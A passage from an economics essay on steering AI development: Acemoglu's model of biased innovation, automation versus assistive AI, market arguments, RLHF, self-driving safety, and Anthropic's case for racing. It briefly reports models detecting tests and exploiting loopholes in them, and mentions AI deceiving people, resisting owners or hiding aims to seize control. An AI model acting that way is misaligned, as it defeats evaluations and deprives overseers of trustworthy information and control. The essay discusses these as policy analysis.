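
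Let *M* be the amount of technology 2 relative to technology 1 that the market produces, and let *S* be the amount that would be best for society. Then

*S*/*M* = [(*m*₁/*m*₂) × (1 + *m*₂)/(1 + *m*₁) × (1 − *t*₂)/(1 − *t*₁)]^*k*

where *m* is a technology's markup and *t* is its external harm relative to what it adds to output. If both technologies have the same markup and do the same harm, everything in the brackets cancels to 1, and the market gets the direction right. This is the uniform gap again. The power *k* is larger when one technology can easily replace the other, and when past research makes further research of the same kind easier. Both make researchers respond more strongly to any difference in reward, so small differences can have large effects.

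Acemoglu applied the model to automation using patents from 66 countries whose workforces were ageing at different rates. An ageing workforce leaves fewer people for manual jobs, which makes automation more profitable, and he used this to estimate how readily research follows profit. He estimated the harm from evidence that workers who lose their jobs end up earning about 15% less. Combined with estimates of how many jobs robots replace, this gives *t*₂ = 0.07. He assumed that the alternative does no such harm and has the same markup, and his estimates make *k* about 2.8. The ratio is then 0.93^2.8, or about 0.82, so the best mix would have 18% less automation relative to other technology than the market produces.

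This mistake costs only about 1% of consumption, or 0.2% if half of workers lose nothing when they change jobs. Other versions of the calculation produce larger distortions. In one, the best ratio is only 0.34 times the market's.

In health care, Acemoglu compares technologies that treat disease with those that prevent it. He estimates that companies making treatments charge 170% more than their production costs, compared with 46% for companies in prevention. The best ratio of treatment to prevention would be about 43% of the current ratio, and the gap causes a loss equal to 5% or 6% of health care consumption. This fits the cancer evidence, though the accounts of large companies give only a rough idea of the markup on any one product.

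For energy, Acemoglu looks at patents for cleaner and dirtier cars. The best ratio of dirty to clean technology is around half the market's if we count only the damage that carbon emissions do within the United States, and close to zero if we count damage everywhere. The model shows how strongly research responds once we have decided how much harm a technology does, but we can't use it to decide how much harm that is. Acemoglu calls the results suggestive.

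He also argues that taxing the harm may not be enough, because decades of work on petrol engines have made further work on them easier. Clean technology therefore starts behind even when the price of fuel reflects its harm. With a carbon tax alone, the change to clean energy would be slower and cost more in its early years than if governments also supported clean research.

### AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them

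Economists have mostly applied this theory to AI by asking whether companies will develop too much AI that replaces workers and too little that makes them more productive. To argue that they will, economists need to explain why an employer saves more by replacing a worker than society does. Job loss alone is not automatically an externality in the relevant sense, because if the worker could immediately find an equally good job, the employer's saving would be a real gain to society.

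Acemoglu's reason is that many jobs pay more than the worker could get elsewhere. For example, a worker might earn $30 an hour but 15% less, or $25.50, in the next best job. An AI system that does the same work for $28 an hour saves the employer $2 but costs the worker $4.50. The replacement is profitable but wasteful, because it uses $28 of computing to free labour worth $25.50. Companies will therefore put some effort into automation that saves them money but makes people worse off overall.

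Acemoglu suggests a further reason, unrelated to profit. Many AI researchers see matching human performance as the most impressive goal, and this may lead them towards automation even when helping workers would be just as profitable. He leaves this out of his estimates because it is hard to measure. If he is right, replacing the profit motive would not remove the bias towards automation.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, are more concerned with who gains and who loses. They cite intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of AI that is good for workers. In their framework, an innovation helps workers more if it complements their labour, and its value also depends on how well paid those workers are and how large a part labour plays in producing the goods. A tool that raises the productivity of care assistants would then be worth more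 than its profits suggest, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person.

Steering research is one way to help the people who lose, and another is for governments to tax the winners and give the money to everyone else. In the 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that steering is more useful the worse a country's safety net works. They also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the value of steering first rises and then falls. It falls because protecting jobs makes little sense once they are worth very little, and redistributing income works better. Steering should then aim at technology that improves people's lives rather than their productivity at work.

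The case for worker-friendly AI therefore depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI remains an imperfect substitute for people for several decades, directing research towards tools that assist workers could do a lot of good. But if AI can soon do nearly all work more cheaply than people, the same effort would only delay the replacement of workers, who would need another source of income.

### Defensive tools and harms that are hard to trace

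The theory also supports Buterin's concern that defensive technologies are hard to charge for. An AI tool that finds and repairs flaws in free software used by 10,000 organisations might cost $10 million to build. The repairs would be worth $5,000 to each organisation, or $50 million in total, but no organisation would pay $10 million for a benefit of $5,000. The developer could instead sell private scans at $2,000 each and earn $20 million if every organisation bought one. A developer seeking profit would therefore choose the scanning service, which protects only those who pay, even though publishing the repairs would protect everybody.

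We should therefore expect companies to supply plenty of security products for large businesses and much less protection for the public. Nobody seems to have measured this shortfall in defensive AI as carefully as Budish and colleagues measured the one in cancer drugs, but their findings suggest it will be worse for slow projects, such as defences against attacks that may be ten years away.

Companies also have too little reason to avoid harm when nobody can make them pay for it. Suppose a scammer uses AI to take $50 from each of a million people. The victims lose $50 million in total, but hardly any of them would go to court over $50. Even a determined victim might not know which model the scammer used, or whether the scam would have worked without it. The incentive is weaker still if the company would only have to pay years later. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats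 a $100 million bill due in twenty years as a cost of about $15 million today.

Researchers often can't say how large the harms are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments must either act early and risk choosing measures that don't work, or wait and leave people exposed. Cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A court or an insurer would need such data to set a price on the harm.

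The Framingham study gave drug companies a quick and reliable sign that a drug would work. A quick test of whether an AI model was safe would be just as valuable, but Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder. Models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a good result may not predict how they will behave in ordinary use. The same report, in a passage quoted by CNAS, adds that competition may lead companies to give up some work on reducing risk in order to release products sooner.

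CNAS wants to make more use of market incentives. It recommends that legislators settle in advance who is liable when AI causes harm, and that governments encourage a market in AI insurance and require safety in the AI they buy. Liability and insurance work like the charge on project A, by making harmful products less profitable. They would do little for a project like B, whose main problem is that nobody pays for the good it does. Government purchases could help such a project more, if officials were willing to pay for protection that also benefits people outside government.

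### Lower prices and unknown returns

One reply to the worry about automation is that automation also lowers prices. If an AI system does $30-an-hour work for $20 and competition forces employers to pass on the saving, customers gain $10 an hour and the worker loses $4.50. Society is better off overall and could in principle compensate the worker with money left over. Nordhaus's findings support this reply. If innovators keep only a few per cent of the gains from their inventions, nearly all of the rest goes to customers, including workers replaced by machines.

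The reply is strong when AI is much cheaper than the worker, but weak when it is only slightly cheaper. In the earlier example, passing on the full $2 would not make up for the worker's loss. Cheaper goods also do little to help somebody who has lost most of their income, unless the government compensates them. I think there is some evidence of a harmful bias towards automation, but it is fairly weak, because Acemoglu's main estimate of the bias's cost is small and comes from industrial automation rather than today's AI.

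A more serious difficulty is that nobody observes social returns. An official could find out what projects A and B cost and perhaps what they would earn, but we made up their social returns of 130 and 300 for the example. If the official believes that B is worth 300 and pays the company to choose it, when its true value is 90, society loses 10 and gives up the 30 it would have gained from A. If Stiglitz is right that private rewards and social returns always differ markedly in innovation, the official needs to know how large the gap is in each field, because knowing only that it exists doesn't help in choosing between projects.

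*How innovation affects labor markets* (2022), a Brookings paper, points out that much of an innovation's effect on workers depends on how the whole economy adjusts, which is not immediately obvious to the people developing it. An AI tool for accountants might put some of them out of work, or it might make accounting so cheap that many more small firms hire an accountant. Company managers can't reliably predict these effects either, but they can make a profit without doing so, whereas a planner who wants to help workers has to predict them.

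Acemoglu accepts that governments may do worse than markets. He cites research finding that recent Chinese industrial policy failed to make firms more productive, and that the US Defense Department got more from contracts that let researchers propose ideas than from contracts that specified what to build. He proposes letting companies and scientists choose the projects and correcting only for differences that officials can measure, such as pollution and markups, so that officials would not need to guess which invention will succeed.

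This answer works better for some fields than for others. Carbon dioxide is one of the easiest externalities to measure, yet Acemoglu's figure for the damage from a tonne is $26 if we count only the United States and $185 if we count the world. Depending on which figure we use, society should have either half as much research on dirty cars or almost none. Harm from AI doesn't even have an agreed unit, as Nielsen's proposed tax showed.

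Some corrections need much less information. Budish and colleagues suggest starting a drug's patent term when the company can sell the drug, so that a long trial no longer uses up the protected years. Officials would only need to know the date they approved the drug. They could also give larger subsidies to research that needs longer trials, without deciding which compounds are promising. Both rules work because the length of a trial is easy to observe and is a good indicator of whether companies will neglect the research. Nobody has yet found an indicator for AI research that is as easy to observe.

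## The case for letting markets set the direction

If officials can't see what research AI companies are neglecting, leaving the choice to markets may be the best they can do. Some people favour markets because they trust prices more than experts. Others expect customers to insist on safe products, or careless companies to go out of business. Still others think nobody can choose the direction of technology, so there is no point in trying.

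### Prices and scattered knowledge

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, takes his main argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and much of it is never written down. Planners could not collect it all, but prices let people act on it anyway. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, although hardly any of them know why.

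The same reasoning applies to AI chips. Suppose a drug company would pay up to $5 an hour for a chip, a film studio $3 and a bank $2, and there are only two chips. At a price of $2.50, the drug company and the studio get them, and nobody has to decide whether drugs matter more than films. If the bank then finds that AI catches far more fraud than it expected, it can outbid the studio without any official needing to know.

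Andreessen also thinks markets are good at correcting mistakes. A company that loses its customers must change or close, whereas a government programme can carry on for years. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows what it will be most useful for. Thousands of companies can try different uses with their own money, and most can be wrong without doing much damage. Andreessen considers delay far more dangerous, and describes preventing an AI that would have saved lives as a form of murder.

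Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who joined Buterin and Dourado for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), applies similar reasoning to the fear that AI will escape human control. He expects many organisations to supply many competing AI systems, and thinks law and competition will make them behave well enough, much as they do with companies today. For decades he has also promoted prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds show what the bettors collectively believe. A prediction market could estimate a risk that no product's price reflects, though people who bet correctly on human extinction could not collect their winnings.

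Hayek's argument is much stronger against planning an economy than against correcting prices, because a correction such as a carbon tax still lets each factory decide how to respond. Prices need correcting because they leave out externalities, no matter how much other knowledge they reflect.

Andreessen cites Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But the 2% figure is an average, and a company could pass on 98% of the value of everything it makes and still neglect the most valuable things it could have made.

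Prices also guide the largest decisions in AI less than one would expect from Hayek's argument. When Anthropic commits hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, its managers have to guess what future models will be worth, because models that don't exist yet have no market price. Seven founders control just over half of the votes, so the company decides rather like a committee, although the members of this one lose money when they are wrong. The case for relying on prices is therefore stronger for the uses of AI, where thousands of businesses are experimenting, than for the training of frontier models, where a handful of people decide.

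### Safety that customers pay for

A different argument is that customers want AI that follows instructions, so companies will make AI controllable in order to sell it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and predict that market forces will keep people in control of it because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense.

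Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations generally adopt technology this way, giving a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less.

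Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that buyers are cautious. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Simple models are easier to understand and check, and Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason newer methods have spread so slowly in these fields.

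The best example of safety work that is also product work is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that has learned only to predict text may respond to a request for a recipe with another request for a recipe. To train it to be helpful, a developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. A second model then learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. In the usual version,

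probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores two points more than B, for instance, the scoring model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to produce high-scoring answers.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique in 2017, partly because they worried that nobody could write down exactly what an AI system should aim for. It proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At least for these people, training the model to follow instructions improved its answers more than making it over a hundred times bigger. Narayanan and Kapoor credit this kind of training with reducing harmful and biased answers and making language models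 fit to sell.

However, the technique only teaches a model to produce answers that people like. A wrong answer may still get a high score if the people comparing answers can't see the error. Customers have the same limitation, so they will pay much less to remove faults they don't notice than faults they do.

Some customers also want to use the model to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer is marketing a product or trying to steal passwords. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to a paying thief. They conclude that the main defences must lie outside the model, for example in email filters. Training AI to be more obedient therefore protects customers from the AI, but it doesn't stop them from using it to harm other people.

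At least one prominent executive has become less confident that better products will automatically behave well. According to the show notes for Shapira's podcast episode *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he used to think alignment would "just fall out" but no longer does.

### How often models guess

Leading models differ considerably in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, which we might not expect if customers strongly rewarded reliability. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models difficult factual questions and calculates this rate from the questions each model fails to answer correctly.

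| Model | Effort setting | Share of these questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% |

The figure for OpenAI comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one that guesses at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions, while the one that guesses at Gemini 4 Argon's rate would give about 2 wrong answers and decline 38.

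A high rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors overall, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would give only about 6 wrong answers.

Customers may also have good reasons to want different amounts of guessing. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a customer, "I don't know" is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs *c*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, so the customer wants it to guess whenever

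*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

A programmer who can test a suggestion in a minute might have a *c* of 0.25, and would want a guess whenever it had more than a 20% chance of being right. A lawyer who might cite a case that doesn't exist could have a *c* of 9, and would want a guess only if it had at least a 90% chance of being right. Anthropic earns much of its money from people who write software, so its customers may tolerate guesses that a law firm would not.

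This would make the spread in the table a sign of a healthy market, but it doesn't help people who are not customers. Suppose a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm to the customer and 8 to other people. The customer wants the model to guess whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right, but the best threshold for everybody together is 90%. A company that gave its customers what they wanted would sell a model that guessed too often.

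The low figures for Google's models show that a leading company can make a model that rarely guesses, though perhaps by weakening other abilities. Caution doesn't seem to have been enough to create excitement in the market, since Shapira describes the release of Gemini 4 Argon as "lukewarm". The table is evidence against the claim that buyers will force every company to make its AI reliable. It is weaker evidence about whether buyers will force companies to prevent serious failures of control, which customers may care about much more than wrong answers to hard questions.

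### Whether careless companies fail

Even if customers don't ask for safety, a company that causes accidents may lose its reputation or its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers.

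Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in success between self-driving car companies. Waymo now leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. When they wrote, Cruise was about to close and Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations, though they thought it too early to say how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt the company.

Four companies is a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Waymo started early and had a very rich parent, so it may have been careful partly because it had the money to wait. The link between safety and failure is clearest at Cruise. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. The Star's *AI and self-driving cars were once practically synonymous* (2024) reports that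 Cruise also had to recall its cars, and the following year it agreed to recall 1,200 of them because they braked too hard.

Neither the woman Cruise injured nor the pedestrian killed by one of Uber's test cars in Arizona in 2018 was a customer. Careless companies can therefore suffer for harming outsiders, but Cruise suffered because a regulator could take away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation small but helpful, which seems too modest given that they also say losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

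Smaller harms to outsiders may go unpunished. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes a power cut in San Francisco that shut off traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops but sometimes sent confirmation requests to remote staff, who couldn't answer them fast enough. Several cars stopped at the same junctions, and other drivers had to get around them. A local politician called for a hearing, but the delayed drivers had no way to charge Waymo for the delay.

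Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample is social media, where companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling and have arguably neglected safety. When a car hits someone, everybody can see which company made it, but when a teenager becomes depressed after years of using several apps, researchers still argue about whether any of them caused it. Victims of chatbots have sued some companies, but many harms from AI will be as hard to trace as those from social media.

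A company's failure is also a poor safeguard against a disaster that can happen only once. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that would destroy it and do $100 trillion of damage in total. Its owners lose an average of $1.5 billion a year to this risk, so they would pay up to that amount each year to remove it. Society would gain from spending up to $100 billion a year, but the threat of bankruptcy gives the owners no reason to spend more than their $1.5 billion.

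Self-driving cars improved because engineers could learn from each crash and regulators could act before the next one. In May 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post on the "irretrievability" of failures with superintelligent AI. Shapira (2026) discusses the post in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that a company could be so powerful that it takes civilisation down with it, and that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. But they think such concentrated power is the real problem, and that it is speculative to suppose an AI would hide its aims until it can seize control. They expect developers to catch deception by testing AI systems and examining their internal workings. This depends on good tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

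Hanson has proposed a way to make companies pay for disasters before they happen. Courts would start with the damages for an ordinary accident and multiply them by a fixed factor for each warning sign, from a list of eight, that contributed to it. The signs include the AI deceiving people or resisting its owners. If the factor were 3, an AI that did $1 million of harm with four contributing signs would cost its owner more than $81 million. Companies would then have a financial reason to prevent small failures that resemble the beginning of a large one. The proposal is ingenious, but a legislature would have to write the rule, and it works only if small failures come first.

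### Selling safety for profit

Most organisations that specialise in AI safety are charities. A LessWrong contributor argued in 2026 that more of them should be businesses, because companies invest in safety when they fear lawsuits, fines, anxious investors or the loss of good staff. The proposed model is computer security, where companies began to pay for protection as break-ins became more expensive, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it.

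AI safety charities depend on a few donors. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in roughly six months of 2022, then closed when the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Businesses can raise much more capital, and they learn quickly from customers whether their product is useful. A charity may spend a year on research that pleases its donors before learning that nobody needs it. Successful founders can also spend their profits on further safety work.

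These are good reasons to sell any safety product that has a buyer. For example, a company could sell businesses a monitoring service that stops their AI agents from deleting files or leaking secrets. The buyer would bear most of the losses from such accidents, so it would have an incentive to pay for effective monitoring.

The difficulty comes when the people who need protection are not the ones paying. Critics on LessWrong replied that customers care mostly about their own problems, so a safety business will gradually shift to working on those, and its founders will find each step easy to justify. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess the investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI developer that pays for a safety audit also wants a good result, and can hire another auditor if it doesn't get one.

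The comparison with computer security is also limited, because that industry grew after its customers had suffered many break-ins. A business selling protection against an unprecedented disaster would have to persuade customers with arguments, as charities do with donors.

### Can anyone choose the direction?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think much of this dispute is pointless because they believe physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than the captain of a ship.

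*Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post, divides their argument into two parts. The first is that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which each invention makes others possible, rather than design it. The second is that nobody controls the path we take through it. On this view, it makes little difference whether a company chooses AI that replaces workers or AI that assists them. If an assisted worker can do a task for $20 and an AI system can do it alone for $5, firms that keep the worker will lose their customers to firms that don't.

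History gives this view some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so we would still have telephones if Bell had taken up another career. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and people in the Americas and Eurasia invented farming, cities and writing without contact with each other.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip company Extropic, reaches a similar position for different reasons. Under the name Beff Jezos, he helped found effective accelerationism, which treats growth as part of matter's natural tendency to organise itself in ways that capture and use more energy. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, he and Buterin mainly debated whether anyone can steer acceleration.

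According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article about the debate, Verdon thinks broad competition spreads power faster than regulation or clever design can concentrate it. In this view, slowing down to build safeguards may also let less scrupulous developers get ahead. Buterin fears that one developer's lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Earlier in 2026, he contrasted choosing a good direction with "undifferentiated acceleration" in a post quoted by Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

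The article also mentions a criticism of Buterin's plans that weakens Verdon's case too. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make or afford. Neither decentralised software nor faster competition among the few companies that have the chips changes this. Having so few suppliers also makes it unusually easy for governments to intervene.

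A valuable technology that people knew how to build but left largely unused for decades would be evidence against the claim that nobody can choose. Nuclear power comes close. Engineers in France and Germany had the same knowledge, but France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash severely limited nuclear power in many countries. Human cloning is another candidate. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and governments have banned the cloning of people with little apparent difficulty.

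A determinist can reply that Germany had other sources of energy and that hardly anybody needs a clone, whereas AI that does all work would be worth far more. That may be right, but if determinists decide only in hindsight that each abandoned technology was not valuable enough, no evidence could refute their theory. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how valuable a technology must be for the theory to apply, and how long a delay would prove them wrong.

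Evidence about timing also matters, because Buterin wants to change the order in which technologies arrive, which doesn't require permanently preventing any of them. The ozone treaty and solar subsidies both changed when technologies arrived. Even if full automation is inevitable, it could arrive before or after good defences. *Human agency at stake* discusses a similar reply to Mechanize, that accidents of history can send technology down paths that later diverge.

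In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, attacks the practical conclusion of Mechanize's essay, which he reads as saying that you can't beat them, so you might as well join them. That argument has some force for a single company, because its rivals will probably build whatever it refuses to build. It has much less force for a government, or for all the companies together. And if the future were fixed, Mechanize's own work would hardly affect it either.

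Verdon himself seems to accept that people can sometimes choose. According to a listener's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, he agreed in an earlier debate, after some resistance, that it might be right to ban some technologies. A ban would make sense only if it could have an effect.

We may soon learn more from the fight over data centres. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on them, and a "yes" vote on 28 of these was a vote to limit building, according to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*. If developers built the same capacity elsewhere, that would support Mechanize's argument. Buterin, who favours slower growth in computing power, expects limits to have a real but modest effect. He argues that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two.

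### Profit as one influence among several

Companies already have to deal with courts, regulators, voters and their own employees as well as customers. This strengthens some arguments for markets and weakens others. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge remains strong, because once a government has put a price on a harm or banned the worst uses, buyers and sellers still know much more than officials about which remaining uses are worth having.

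The argument that customers pay for safety also holds, within limits. It implies that donors and governments shouldn't spend much on making chatbots follow instructions, because companies will do that anyway. Donations and public money will do more good where the people who benefit aren't customers, or where the danger has not yet appeared.

The claim that careless companies fail depends on rules as well as profit. Narayanan and Kapoor say that competition on safety has often been a race to the bottom, as in American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies could leave workers and passengers to bear the cost of accidents, and customers found it hard to judge what was safe. The races ended when regulation made companies bear those costs. Aviation regulators now hold AI to existing safety standards, so a manufacturer gains nothing by using a system that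 doesn't meet them.

Determinism is the weakest argument for letting markets set the direction. Its strong form is false if voters and regulators can change which technologies people build. Even if they can't, an inevitable direction could still be a bad one, so determinism gives us no reason to think profit is a good guide. Many supporters of markets don't believe it either. Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism outright.

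How far the surviving arguments support letting markets set the direction depends on what people use AI for. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses to resemble transport, where people can quickly trace an accident to a company, and others to resemble social media, where people can't quickly trace the harm. A delivery robot that runs someone over is like the transport case. A chatbot that slowly makes millions of people worse at judging what is true is much more like social media, and its maker could stay very profitable for a long time.

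## Whether people worried about AI should build it commercially

Some people who believe AI could be catastrophic have decided to build and sell it. Others with the same fear think they should stay out of the frontier companies, or leave and warn the public. Both groups doubt that ordinary profit-seeking will make AI safe, but they disagree about whether a company with better motives can earn the money it needs without becoming much like its competitors.

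### Anthropic's argument for taking part

Anthropic's founders start from the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it. Many organisations can now train large models, so one company's refusal would have more effect on who builds the most capable AI than on whether anyone does. Dario Amodei made a version of this point in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026). According to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make them "very small".

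Safety researchers need frontier models because some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable systems. For example, nobody could study how a model behaves when it detects a test until models could detect tests. A company at the frontier may also have more influence, because legislators want to hear from the people who build the technology.

Anthropic spends billions of dollars developing frontier models. No AI safety charity could raise that much, so the company needs customers and investors.

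The last step is the race to the top, the theory that if a careful company succeeds commercially, its rivals will copy its safety practices. Amodei gives hiring as an example. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

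Whether all this makes joining worthwhile depends on how much the extra competition hurries everyone else. Imagine that without Anthropic, the leading company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. With Anthropic in the race, there is a 40% chance that Anthropic leads instead, with a risk of only 10%, but its rivals hurry and their risk rises to *r*. The overall risk is then

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × *r*

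This is below 20% if *r* is below about 27%. If commercial pressure makes Anthropic less careful, so that its own risk is 15%, *r* must be below about 23%. But if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices so well that *r* falls below 20%, joining reduces the risk in either case. Nobody knows the real figures, and disagreements about Anthropic are mostly about these three effects.

### How taking part could backfire

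Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, listed actions by Anthropic that seemed hard to reconcile with its stated fears. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

Some of this would have happened anyway, since other companies would have bought many of the same chips. But orders placed years in advance give suppliers a reason to build more factories and data centres, so Anthropic has probably made the industry larger. Its success with coding tools also showed competitors that they could make money from them.

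thezvi objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and that it draws its rivals into both. This is a bad bargain if the best practices anyone has are still inadequate. It also isn't obvious that a company must lead in order to set an example. Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", but by thezvi's account, Amodei's essay accepts that a company can lead a race to the top from second place.

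The other danger is that the business changes the people who run it. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early 2026, wrote in a letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is weak evidence because Sharma gave no examples. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter painfully short of specifics.

The argument for joining the race gives a better reason to worry. If Anthropic can do good only while it remains at the frontier, its managers can defend almost anything that keeps it there as a contribution to safety, including a bigger training run, a faster release or a weaker promise. The argument would support leaving the race only if they came to think Anthropic's influence was worthless. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would have to reach that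 conclusion about its own product.

### Resigning and speaking out

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their promised shares. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before receiving any, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked for their employers for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he gave up money, though giving it up doesn't make him right. People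 often dismiss AI companies' warnings about their own products in this way.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, calls this approach SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He invented the name in order to criticise the idea. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which has three parts:

- Companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect others to continue.
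- Worried employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to race ahead.

Many people accept only part of this view. Someone could think that engineers should stop making models more capable but want safety researchers to stay, or support resignations without wanting the United States to stop AI development alone. thezvi says few people accept all of it.

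The case for resigning is partly moral. If you think your work might kill everyone, the usual response is to stop doing it, and "somebody else would do it anyway" is a poor excuse for most harmful acts. The case is also practical, because politicians can reasonably suspect that insiders who stay don't believe their own warnings, and resigning removes that doubt.

Coxon's resignation shows that quitting can attract enormous attention, but it is less clear what that attention achieved. Investors still flocked to Anthropic's share sale ten weeks later. His posts may have made regulation more likely or encouraged Anthropic to delay its next model, but we can't tell from the order of events.

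### Alexander's defence of Plan C

Alexander doesn't want companies to race if governments can stop them. His first choice is Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to negotiate a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that neither country would trust the other, so they would need an agreement neither could cheat on. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all the existing ones, and keep them in data centres that both sides could inspect. The plan depends on there being only a few companies that can design advanced AI chips. China might accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

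Alexander thinks governments probably won't agree to this in time. He therefore wants to preserve what he calls Plan C, in which companies that care about alignment stay ahead of those that don't and use their lead to make superintelligence safe. If the most worried people leave these companies, Plan C becomes less likely to work, and the decisions are left to colleagues who worry less.

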